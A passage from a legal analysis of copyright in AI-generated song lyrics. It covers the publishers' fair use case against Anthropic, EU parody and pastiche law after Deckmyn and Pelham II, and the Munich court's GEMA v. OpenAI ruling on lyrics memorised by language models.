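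For the first factor, the publishers rely on the passage about commercial remixes in *Warhol* and on *ComicMix*, the Dr. Seuss and *Star Trek* case. For the fourth factor, they list the adaptations they already license, including samples, remixes, karaoke products and greeting cards, and claim that Claude supplies similar adaptations without a licence. Anthropic's arguments about users, guardrails and the lack of measurable harm apply to these replies too.

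At the daylong hearing on 21 October, Lee appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence and said that mash-up lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The remark was not a holding, and judges often test ideas at hearings and later reject them.

The remark still matters, because the publishers' case on mash-ups had looked strong. *ComicMix* is a Ninth Circuit decision, which binds Lee, and the mash-up there lost on all four factors. To reach a different result, she would need to distinguish the AI lyrics. Some of them might borrow only a phrase or two, or comment on the song. She might also find that nobody would license AI mash-ups or accept them as a replacement for the song. *Warhol* leaves some room for this, since Sotomayor wrote that a copier need not always target the original. But it does not support the idea that mixing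 two lyrics is enough by itself.

A ruling that some mash-ups are fair use would also weaken the publishers' case against training. They claim that Anthropic trained Claude to produce unauthorised copies and derivatives, but some of those derivatives would then be lawful.

Lee has also struggled to establish which replies she is judging. On 21 October she asked how to "slice and dice" the case. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at the second hearing, nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output. She seemed receptive to Anthropic at the first hearing but was openly frustrated with it at the second, so neither is a good basis for predicting the result. Her questions do suggest that she may treat different kinds of lyric differently.

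### New lyrics and market dilution

The publishers' most ambitious claim concerns lyrics that copy none of their lines. They argue that training on their songs enabled Claude to write new ones, and that the new lyrics serve the same purpose as human lyrics. For example, an advertiser who needs words for a jingle could get them from Claude instead of paying a songwriter. The publishers do not need to show that the jingle infringes anyone's copyright, because they say it is evidence that the copying done during training harmed their market.

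This theory is called market dilution. The publishers illustrate it with streaming services such as Spotify, which divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each song's share of streams. Suppose the pool is $100 million and a publisher's songs get 10% of the streams. If AI songs then take 3% of all streams and every human song loses streams in proportion, the publisher's income falls from $10 million to $9.7 million, even if the AI songs copy none of its lyrics.

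Chhabria accepted the theory in *Kadrey*. He reasoned that a model lets people make endless songs, articles and books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity, which could undermine both the market for the originals and the incentive to write new ones. He expected that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". Meta won anyway, because the authors had offered too little evidence of such harm. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report on AI training, warning in a passage the publishers quote that the speed and scale of AI output pose "a serious risk of diluting markets for works of the same kind". Courts may find the report persuasive but don't have to follow it.

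Alsup had rejected the theory two days before *Kadrey*. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), he compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a schoolchild cannot produce countless works with almost no effort.

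In its brief supporting Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argues against dilution, saying that the fourth factor should count only harm from the reuse of protected expression. A new song in a familiar style may satisfy a listener who would otherwise have played the original, but the songwriter does not own that style. The group cites a 2015 ruling on Google's searchable library of scanned books. A reader who found a fact in one of Google's short extracts might no longer buy the book, but the court did not count that lost sale as copyright harm because copyright does not protect facts.

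In its brief, the group also objects that the publishers are blaming Anthropic's copying for songs that other people later chose to make with Claude, and that courts should leave a new kind of protection to Congress. Portrait painters once feared that the camera would replace them, but the group says portrait painting recovered.

Anthropic makes the same distinction, writing that fair use "is anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition" (quoted in Complete Music Update, *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use*, 2026).

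The disagreement is over which copying the court should consider. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is right that there is nothing to complain of if the court considers only the new lyric, which takes no expression. But Anthropic did copy whole lyrics for training, and section 107 tells courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market without saying that the harm must come through an infringing work. That wording gives some support to Chhabria's view. However, his view is hard to reconcile with the principle that anyone may compete with a songwriter by writing similar songs, and no appeals court has yet accepted dilution as a reason to reject fair use.

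Even if Lee accepts the theory, the publishers may have trouble with the evidence. They cite an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that by January 2026 it was receiving over 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day, which accounted for 3% of streams. But this figure covers complete recordings made with any tool, and Claude writes only words. At the October hearing, the publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That is about 660 a day, and the lyrics requested may never become songs on a streaming service. Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens demand for their works.

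Anthropic also cites UMG's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The statement is unhelpful to the publishers but does not defeat their case, because the fourth fair use factor also covers potential markets and the effect the practice would have if it became widespread.

The publishers also argue that Anthropic's free copying undermines a new market for training licences, which they have already sold to AI music companies including Udio and Klay Vision. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the same argument from book authors. Any copying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting that fee as harm assumes that the copier needed permission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds that only the largest companies could afford to license a whole web archive.

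### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The publishers also relied on a 2025 ruling against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a rival search tool. A federal judge in Delaware held that this use was not transformative, because ROSS took the summaries to make it easier to build a competitor to Westlaw. The publishers say Anthropic did the same with lyrics.

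On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) in The Rio Times. The court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so it left open whether training a model such as Claude is fair use. The ruling defeats any claim that training is always fair use, and it helps owners whose material is used to build a directly competing product. But it doesn't bind Lee, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit, and a search tool for lawyers competes with Westlaw more directly than a general-purpose chatbot competes with a song.

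### The second suit and its dismissal

In August 2025 the publishers tried to add claims to their first case after learning from Alsup's rulings in *Bartz* that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Lee denied the request that October, as PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026) reports. The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026.

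The later suit covers more than 20,000 songs, as well as sheet music and songbooks, and names Amodei as a defendant. The publishers want over $3 billion, or about $150,000 a song, the most US law allows per work for wilful infringement. At the same rate, the 499 works in the first suit would come to about $75 million.

On 4 November 2026 the court dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The case may therefore continue, and the dismissal does not settle whether training on lyrics is fair use.

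Other music companies have also sued Anthropic. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* covers a suit by Sony Music and Warner Chappell over lyrics and sheet music. BMG's lyrics case is also before Lee, and Anthropic has asked her to dismiss part of it, including the claim about output from newer Claude models. She will hear the request in February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

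### What the decision could mean for the six lyrics

Lee's ruling in the first suit could affect all six lyrics, but in different ways. The copy is exactly what the publishers' investigators obtained. The user who posts it has no fair use defence whatever Lee decides, but her ruling could determine whether Marlow also has a claim against the company that runs the chatbot.

A holding in line with Lee's remark would help the mash-up most. Its defence looked very weak under *ComicMix*, and such a holding would be the first real support for it. The holding might still not cover this lyric, which consists entirely of other people's lines.

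The satire and the tribute contain more new writing than the mash-up, so a generous ruling on mash-ups would probably help them too. A strict ruling would leave their defences weak.

The parody should be safe, because *Campbell* binds Lee and the publishers' main examples are not parodies. However, the publishers claim that Anthropic has no fair use defence for any of their lyrics in Claude's output, whether or not the user asked for them. If Lee accepted that claim in full, the ruling would count against a chatbot company even when the lyric was a good parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has a related worry that guardrails may already be blocking fair uses.

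Dilution is the only open issue for the style lyric. If Lee accepts that theory, lyrics like this one would count as evidence that training harmed the market, but the user could still post the lyric. A company that could not lawfully train on lyrics would then have to license them or leave them out. A model that had never seen "Last Tram Home" could parody it only if the user supplied the words.

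Her decision will not bind other judges, and the losing side can appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

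## Parody and pastiche in European Union law

The European Union's closed list of copyright exceptions includes one for caricature, parody and pastiche, which is the relevant one for reworked lyrics. It appears in Article 5(3)(k) of the 2001 copyright directive (the InfoSoc Directive). The EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind national courts, defined parody in 2014 and pastiche in April 2026. Neither definition requires the writer to mock or criticise the borrowed song, whereas satirists and admirers in the United States tend to lose because they don't do this.

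### An optional exception that became partly compulsory

A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, but Article 5(3) provides only that states "may" adopt the exceptions it lists. The preamble explains that states were given this choice because their legal traditions differed. A state could omit the parody exception, but it could not create an exception that was not on the list. Where a state adopts the parody exception, the exception limits the rights of performers and record producers as well as those of authors, as the Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) explains.

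A user's freedom to post a parody therefore depended on the country, which became awkward once people shared their work on platforms that operate in every member state. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes sharing platforms such as YouTube liable for protected works that users upload, unless the platforms get licences or make serious efforts to keep unlicensed works out. Filters are a cheap way to keep them out, but cannot easily distinguish a parody from a copy. Article 17(7) therefore requires every member state to let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche when they upload. In 2022 the Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to Article 17, but warned that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression.

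The exception is compulsory only for uploads to services that store large amounts of users' material and organise and promote it for profit. Someone who posts a lyric on a personal website depends on the optional exception in national law. A company whose chatbot writes the lyric probably does too, because a chatbot's reply is not a user's upload.

### Parody in French and German law

France had a parody exception long before the directive. Under a rule enacted in 1957 and now in Article L. 122-5 of the Intellectual Property Code, authors who have published a work cannot forbid parody, pastiche or caricature of it that respects "the laws of the genre". In applying those laws, judges looked mainly for a comic purpose and no confusion with the original. In 1988 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted a comic version of Charles Trenet's song "Douce France" in which the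 impressionist Thierry Le Luron kept the tune and changed only the words.

Section 24 of Germany's Copyright Act allowed anyone to publish an independent work created in "free use" of an earlier one, and German judges decided parody cases under that rule by asking how far the new work had distanced itself from the old. But free use was not on the EU's list of permitted exceptions, and in 2019 the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot keep an exception from outside the list. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Is pastiche an autonomous concept of EU copyright law* (2025) traces the present German rule to that ruling.

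The German parliament repealed section 24 and divided its function between sections 23 and 51a. Under section 23, a new work that keeps a sufficient distance from its source does not count as an adaptation. Section 51a, in force since 7 June 2021, lets people copy, distribute and communicate a published work for caricature, parody or pastiche. It applies offline as well as online, so Germany went further than the 2019 directive required. A separate German act makes sharing platforms pay authors for the parodies and pastiches that users upload.

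### Deckmyn and the meaning of parody

Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at the city of Ghent's New Year reception in January 2011. The cover drawing resembled a 1961 cover from the comic series *Suske en Wiske*, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to people who try to pick them up. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent threw the coins, and the people gathering them were people of colour or wore veils. The heirs of the comic's author, Willy Vandersteen, sued, and a Brussels court ordered Deckmyn to stop using the drawing. He appealed, arguing that it was a political cartoon and therefore a parody.

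Belgian judges had gradually added conditions to a parody exception already in the country's law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The concept of parody and the legitimate interests of parodists*. Vandersteen's heirs argued that a parody must be original and funny, criticise something, ridicule the original work and borrow no more than it needs. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice which conditions applied.

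In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that parody has a single meaning throughout the EU. Member states could choose whether to adopt the parody exception, but not how to define parody. The court took the definition from everyday language and found that parody has two essential characteristics: it evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and it expresses humour or mockery.

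The judges refused to add further conditions. A parody does not have to name its source or joke about it, and it needs no originality beyond noticeable differences from the source. It can qualify even if the audience might attribute it to the original author. The judges accepted that courts must interpret exceptions strictly, but held that courts still cannot add conditions found neither in the directive nor in the ordinary meaning of the word "parody". Voorhoof and Hoedt-Rasmussen (2014), in *Case Law, Luxembourg*, called the definition very broad and noted that Belgium in particular had interpreted parody much more narrowly.

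A national court can still refuse to apply the exception to a work that meets the definition of parody. It must make sure that applying the exception strikes a fair balance between the author's interests and the parodist's freedom of expression, in light of all the circumstances. The heirs complained that the calendar associated the comic with a discriminatory message. The Court of Justice said that if the Belgian judges agreed that the message was discriminatory, the heirs had in principle a legitimate interest in keeping the comic from being associated with it.

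This part of the judgment is harder to apply than the definition because the Court gave only one example of a relevant circumstance and did not say how much weight it carries. Even a discriminatory parody therefore does not automatically fall outside the exception. The judgment also does not let authors block a parody merely because they dislike its message. The Court based the heirs' interest on the EU's prohibition of discrimination based on race, colour and ethnic origin, and an author who merely disagrees with a parodist's politics cannot point to a similar rule. A broader reading would leave little of the exception, since few authors want their work used for jokes they find offensive.

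### Why satire can qualify

Deckmyn's calendar was satire by American definitions, because it used the comic *Suske en Wiske* to attack a mayor and did not comment on the comic itself. Under EU law, a work can be a parody whatever its target.

Charles DeVore's campaign song "All She Wants to Do Is Tax" would have had a better chance in Europe. It evoked Don Henley's original, had noticeably different words and mocked Senator Boxer. DeVore would not have lost for mocking her rather than Henley. He would still have needed to win on fair balance, and a judge could have considered that he kept three-quarters of the words and used the song to raise money.

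France's Cour de cassation applied the same principle in 2019. The news magazine *Le Point* had illustrated a cover story about France's troubles with a sculptor's bust of Marianne, the symbol of the Republic, sinking into water. The court accepted the image as parody even though the joke was about the country, not the sculpture.

The American objection to protecting parodies that target something other than the original song is that a satirist can attack a politician without using anyone else's song. The Court of Justice did not answer that argument directly. It reasoned from the meaning of the word "parody" and observed that parody is an appropriate way to express an opinion, whatever the opinion is about. This approach disadvantages songwriters, because other people can use their best-known lines in disputes unrelated to the song. Songwriters' main protection is the fair balance requirement,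 which is less predictable than the American rule because a judge applies it only after considering everything else about the case.

### Pelham II and the meaning of pastiche

The definition of pastiche comes from a dispute over a music sample about two seconds long. The German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. In 1997, Moses Pelham's production company and two composers copied a rhythm sequence from the recording and looped it throughout "Nur mir", a song performed by Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the litigation has lasted more than 20 years.

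In its first judgment in the case, *Pelham I* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a record producer can block even a very short sample unless the new recording alters it so much that the ear cannot recognise it. Germany then adopted section 51a, which gave Pelham a new defence. In 2022 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg divided the case into three periods, as Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* explains. The court found no infringement before 22 December 2002 under the old German law, infringement from then until June 2021, and no infringement after that because of the section 51a exception.

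Kraftwerk's side appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether pastiche is a catch-all covering any artistic engagement with an earlier work, and whether the user must have intended to make a pastiche. The answers mattered because the Hamburg judges, according to the case summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2026), had found that "Nur mir" engaged artistically with the sequence but neither imitated Kraftwerk's style nor expressed humour. In their view, it engaged with the sequence by moving it into another genre where a listener could still recognise the allusion.

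The Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges that hears the Court's most important cases, ruled on 14 April 2026. The judges could not rely much on everyday language this time, because people rarely use the word "pastiche", according to ILN IP Insider's *The EU Court's Nifty Legal Kraftwerk In Finally Defining "Pastiche"* (2026). They looked instead at the word's place in the directive, beside parody and caricature. The Court rejected two readings, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026). Requiring pastiche to be funny would give it the same meaning as parody, and letting it cover everything that evokes an earlier work and differs from it would make the terms parody and caricature unnecessary.

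The law blog TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* divides the Court's definition into four parts:

1. The new creation evokes one or more existing works.
2. It is noticeably different from them.
3. It uses some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects.
4. It does this to engage with them in an "artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such".

Parody shares the first two. The third makes sense in a defence because a writer who takes nothing protected doesn't need one. The word "some" suggests that the writer cannot take everything.

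The fourth part matters most, since dialogue plays the role in pastiche that humour plays in parody. The Court said this dialogue can be an overt imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. It introduced these forms with the words "in particular", so others may also count. "Nur mir" could therefore still qualify as pastiche, although the Hamburg court found that it was neither funny nor a stylistic imitation.

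The dialogue with the earlier work must be open. The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), says that pastiche does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism. A songwriter who uses a line of Marlow's in a new song and hopes nobody will notice therefore cannot rely on the exception.

The test for recognising a pastiche is objective. It is enough that a person familiar with the earlier work can recognise the pastiche, and nobody has to prove what the user intended. The Court chose this test for legal certainty. It can help a writer whose readers are mostly fans, because people who have never heard the song do not have to notice the allusion. It can also defeat a writer who sincerely intended a tribute that nobody else can recognise. According to the IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*, the Court has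 apparently invented a new legal character, comparable to the average consumer in trade mark law, who must also have "the requisite intellectual understanding".

The Court of Justice did not decide who wins, although TechnoLlama describes Kraftwerk as the losing side. The German Federal Court of Justice still has to apply the definition to "Nur mir" and, as far as is publicly known, had not done so by early December 2026.

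### Generous or narrow

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling allows. TechnoLlama expects rightholders to complain that the Court has abandoned decades of strict interpretation and allowed something like fair use. *Pelham II case* (2026), by the Spanish law firm ECIJA, calls the judgment a turning point for businesses that depend on creative reuse, especially in music and audiovisual media. Mondaq's *Second CJEU ruling in the Pelham case defines the notion of pastiche* says "Nur mir" arguably qualifies as pastiche, but stresses that pastiche is not a catch-all for uses that fail every other exception.

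The Court's changed approach to exceptions supports the generous view. In *Deckmyn* it started from the rule that exceptions must be interpreted strictly, but in *Pelham II* it held that this rule does not apply to pastiche. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, traces the shift to a group of 2019 judgments in which the Court kept the closed list of exceptions but interpreted some of them in light of fundamental rights. Migliore also notes that humour is now only one of several forms of dialogue.

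The IPKat reads the judgment more narrowly. Before the ruling, some lawyers had recommended pastiche as a defence for nearly every creative reuse, and the blog points out that the Court refused to go that far. On this reading, a user can justify borrowing only through a dialogue with the earlier work or its author that an outsider can identify. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly says in *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026) that pastiche "is not a broad creative licence".

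Both sides can quote the judgment, which the IPKat calls a patchwork of standards from the Court's earlier cases. They disagree mainly about what counts as dialogue. Most remixes will qualify if putting a borrowed element in a new setting is enough, but many will not if the new work has to respond to the old one in some way. The Court's refusal to make pastiche a catch-all favours the stricter view, because almost every reuse puts something in a new setting. But the Hamburg court considered a change of genre sufficient, and the Court of Justice repeated that finding in its press release without criticising it. The German court's decision on "Nur mir" should show which view prevails, at least for music.

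*Pelham II* does not mention the three-step test, which Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive applies to every exception, including pastiche. The IPKat suggests that the Court implicitly set limits of its own when it rejected the broadest definition. TechnoLlama and Migliore warn against assuming that the Court's silence abolished the test.

### What commentators expect for AI output

TechnoLlama argues that the new definition covers much of what generative AI produces. It gives the example of a picture of a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt, which evokes Klimt's paintings, differs from all of them, uses their gold leaf and ornament, and may engage with them openly. An admiring picture like this could not be a parody, and no other exception obviously covered it before. Because the test is objective, a model's lack of intention to make a pastiche is no longer an objection. The blog was more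 cautious before the ruling, although a German case about the artist Martin Eder had already treated some remixing as pastiche.

The Klimt example is a limited guide to copyright because Klimt died in 1918 and his paintings are out of copyright. For living artists, the pastiche exception matters only when the output copies more than their style, such as a line from a songwriter's lyrics.

Even then, Migliore and TechnoLlama agree that the exception should not cover memorised text that a model returns unchanged, because copying a work does not create a dialogue with it. TechnoLlama adds that generic output does not qualify either. For example, a fantasy landscape assembled from the common features of thousands of pictures is not in dialogue with any of them.

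Migliore points out that AI users may copy part of a work they have never heard of, because they don't control what is in the training data. Human artists seldom have this problem. The result could still be a pastiche under the objective test, since an informed reader might see one. But a borrowed line that nobody chose is unlikely to look like a reply to its source.

The three-step test may be the main obstacle for AI companies. Migliore argues that large volumes of cheap output could replace commissioned work and so conflict with normal exploitation, even if each item is a pastiche. This would affect a company that sells millions of lyrics far more than a fan who posts one. According to Migliore, the European Parliament passed a resolution in 2026 asking the European Commission to prevent infringing AI output while keeping exceptions such as pastiche available.

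German courts have not yet ruled on the pastiche defence in section 51a in an AI music case. In July 2026 the Munich regional court, in LG München I (2026), ordered the music generator Suno to stop reproducing altered versions of songs including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Suno argued that the originals were not recognisable in the output and that users were responsible for it, but the judgment does not list pastiche among the company's defences. Section 51a is also not among the provisions listed at the head of the same court's ruling against OpenAI, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

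### The six lyrics under EU law

Suppose again that a person wrote each lyric and posted it for free, this time in Germany or another member state that has adopted the whole exception.

The copy is neither parody nor pastiche, because it reproduces "Last Tram Home" without noticeable differences and contains no humour or dialogue with the song. A fan who posts it out of love for the song has no stronger case, because the dialogue must be evident in the text itself.

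The parody meets both parts of the *Deckmyn* definition. Anyone can see that the fines and the filthy cold are not in Marlow's song and are there to be funny. Nothing in the parody is discriminatory, and it would not replace the original or a licensed version. It probably counts as a pastiche too, since it engages humorously and critically with her lines. A court in the EU would very probably allow it, as an American court would.

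The satire would probably succeed in the EU, where the answer differs from the American one. It keeps Marlow's opening line and rhymes but is clearly a different text, and it mocks the transport minister, which is enough for a parody under EU law. Fair balance should also favour the writer, because criticism of a minister is political speech and the lyric borrows less than half of the song. Marlow may admire the minister, but she would have little basis under *Deckmyn* for objecting on that ground. Her objection would be much stronger if the verse blamed the tram cuts on passengers of a particular ethnic origin.

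The tribute isn't funny, so it cannot be a parody, but it comes close to the Court's description of a pastiche. The fan addresses Marlow directly ("Your last tram home"), reuses her lantern, her rain and her fogged-up glass, and replies by describing a different life in the same town. A reader who knows the song will recognise the reply even without the dedication, but the dedication removes any suspicion that the fan is hiding the source.

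Marlow's best argument against the tribute would be the three-step test, because a songwriter might license an answer to a popular song. One free lyric on a web page is unlikely to damage that market, so the fan may succeed in the EU with a lyric that would probably infringe in the United States. A publisher who sold a book of such tributes would be at greater risk of failing the test.

The mash-up probably does not qualify as a pastiche. The definition allows a pastiche to evoke more than one work, and the combined verse differs from both songs. Readers who know the songs will recognise every line, but they must also be able to recognise a dialogue between them, and the writer has added no words, label or visible reason for the combination. The best counter-argument is that if moving a rhythm into another genre is dialogue, as in "Nur mir", then placing Marlow's tram beside another writer's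 broken lift might be too, since both songs are about getting home to someone. However, "Nur mir" surrounded two seconds of Kraftwerk with a new song, whereas the mash-up consists entirely of borrowed lines and uses half of Marlow's lyric. A version with a visible dialogue between the two songs would have a better chance.

The style lyric should need no exception, because it takes none of Marlow's lines. Nicholas Emiliou, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *Pelham II*, warned that closely imitating the style of a single work may also take protected elements from it. Marlow might point out that "a thimble full of thunder" is built like "a lantern full of rain", but one shared construction with different words is very probably too little to protect. If a court disagreed, the writer could still argue that the lyric is an overt imitation of her style, which the Court of Justice expressly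 included in pastiche.

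## Memorised lyrics before German and English courts

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a trained AI model contains copies of its training material. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that two of OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. The High Court in London found that an image generator contained no copies of the photographs it was trained on. The facts of the Munich case are close to those of the copy, the test lyric in which a chatbot returns Marlow's words unchanged.

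### Nine songs and a few simple questions

GEMA collects royalties in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued OpenAI's Irish and American companies over Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Jan Vetter's "Junge", "36 Grad" by Inga Humpe and three co-writers, and Rolf Zuckowski's "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist".

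The published judgment of LG München I lists the prompts that GEMA's lawyers typed into ChatGPT. They asked in German for a song's lyrics by title, or for its chorus, and then for the first and second verses. They used GPT-4 and customised versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers. Some replies contained most of a song, while others mixed a few correct lines with invented ones.

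OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these replies by repeating its prompts and telling the customised versions that they were experts who knew every lyric. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 questions with one-word answers. One answer was the surname of Manuel Neuer, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, because "neuer" is also a German word for "new". Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

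The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA's case. OpenAI had needed 13 carefully chosen clues to extract a few lines, and the words came from those clues. GEMA had supplied little more than a title, so the lyrics in its tests could only have come from the model.

### How the court inferred memorisation

The judges inferred that the models had memorised the lyrics, although no one showed the court where in the models the lyrics were. OpenAI accepted that all nine lyrics were in its training data, the replies to simple prompts were recognisably the same lyrics, and the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The judges relied on published research for the premise that models can memorise training data.

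This inference is strong for the songs that ChatGPT returned almost in full, but weaker for "Männer", where the reply at issue had only the first four lines right. GEMA argued that the models had retained every lyric completely, and that the errors arose because ChatGPT picks some words at random. The court agreed that the models had absorbed the lyrics completely, but four correct lines alone prove only that the model retained those four.

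### Why the parameters counted as a copy

EU law gives authors control over copies made "by any means and in any form". German courts define a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The Munich court therefore had to decide whether the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters (their weights), and whether people could perceive the lyrics through those parameters.

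On fixation, OpenAI argued that parameters record patterns learned from the whole training set, and that nobody could point to a set of data that was "Atemlos". The judges replied that the law does not require a separate, identifiable file. They compared the parameters to an MP3, which is legally a copy of a recording even though it discards the sounds people cannot hear, and to a type of JPEG that scatters its information throughout the file. They considered it enough that the model could generate words that recognisably reproduced the lyric, and did not need to know exactly how memorisation works.

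Perceptibility was easier to establish, because anyone could read the lyrics by asking ChatGPT a simple question. Reading them required ChatGPT, but hearing an MP3 also requires a device.

The court held that the replies were further copies, stored in the memory of the user's device and in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. It also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, since anyone with an internet connection could request them. It held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for both infringements.

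The finding about the parameters matters because filtering ChatGPT's replies would leave the lyrics in the model. OpenAI told the court that no known method could make a trained model unlearn a particular text. The judges answered that OpenAI could buy a licence or train a new model, which it estimated would take six months. They ordered it to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in its models and in ChatGPT's replies, or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. They also held it liable for damages, with the amount still to be determined, and refused it a six-month grace period.

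### The text and data mining exception

OpenAI's main defence was the EU exception for text and data mining, in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive and section 44b of the German act. It allows anyone, including a company, to copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Owners can opt out, but those who do not opt out receive no payment.

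The judges divided the life of a model into three phases:

1. The developer collects texts and converts them into a machine-readable form.
2. The developer trains the model on them.
3. People use the trained model.

The exception covers the copies made in the first phase, because they are made to prepare for analysis. GEMA had not sued over those copies. The analysis in the second phase does not infringe copyright when it extracts only information, such as rules of syntax or which words tend to occur together, because copyright does not protect such information.

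The memorised lyrics were different because the texts themselves remained in the models. The exception covers only copies made for text and data mining, and a lyric that stays in a finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI's description of memorisation as a "rare bug" did not help its case, because it meant the company had not made these copies for mining or any other purpose.

The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. Legislators had let companies mine works for free because they expected minimal harm to owners. A model that can reproduce a whole lyric does more harm than that, and the judges saw no reason why songwriters should bear a risk the developer had created.

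Because the exception did not cover the memorised lyrics, the court did not have to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out. GEMA had put a notice on its website. OpenAI argued that the notice was not machine-readable and that website owners should use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on other people's websites cannot edit those sites' files, so whether a notice like GEMA's is enough will matter in any case where the exception does apply.

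Readers of the judgment disagree about how much training it allows. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) welcomes it as confirmation that the exception covers AI training as long as the model does not memorise the works. But the judges added that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. OpenAI had told the court that it could not entirely prevent memorisation. Read literally, this passage could make much of today's training on protected works unlawful in Germany, although the order itself covers only the nine lyrics.

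### Altered and partly invented lyrics

OpenAI argued that nearly all the replies were hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up, and so were not copies. The court held that a changed lyric still infringes if the creative elements of the original remain recognisable, even when the two texts make a different overall impression.

For five of the songs, ChatGPT had returned so much of the text that the judges saw no room for doubt. They examined the other four more closely. The reply for "36 Grad" contained the correct 25-word chorus and an invented verse. The correct part of "Männer" was only 15 words long, but the judges found it original enough for protection because of its repeated sentence pattern and its contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. The reply for "Es schneit" had a correct chorus and invented verses. The judges did not accept the invented lines in any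 of these replies as an excuse for the copied ones.

GEMA lost on one point, its request to stop OpenAI from attributing the altered lyrics to the original songwriters. GEMA argued that this violated their general right of personality, which protects a person's identity and reputation under German law. The claim failed for "36 Grad" and "Junge" because ChatGPT had named the bands that perform the songs, not the people who wrote them.

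For the other songs, the court held that this right protects authors against being credited with somebody else's work, so it did not cover a garbled version of "Männer", which is still an adaptation of Grönemeyer's own lyric. The false credit also affected only the songwriters' professional lives, where German law protects personality less, and had no serious effects such as social exclusion. The judges did not decide whether the changes violated the moral right of integrity, because they had already banned the replies on other grounds.

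### Pastiche but not parody

OpenAI also relied on section 51a, Germany's parody and pastiche exception. The court treated this as a pastiche defence and rejected it. Pastiche requires artistic engagement with an earlier work, and the judges held that a model cannot engage artistically because it has no personality to express. They added that GEMA's simple prompts had no artistic content either.

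The Court of Justice's *Pelham II* judgment, issued five months later, casts doubt on the argument about personality because its test for pastiche doesn't require proof of intention. OpenAI would probably still lose, since reproducing a song's own words on request, with a few mistakes, does not create a dialogue with the song.

The court did not consider parody separately. GEMA's lawyers had not asked ChatGPT for a humorous version of any song, and it had not produced one. *GEMA v. OpenAI* therefore does not decide whether an AI-generated parody is lawful.

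### Objections to treating parameters as copies

According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, most scholars share the Munich court's view that memorisation is reproduction. Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine are among the minority who disagree, arguing that nobody can identify a specific work within a model's parameters.

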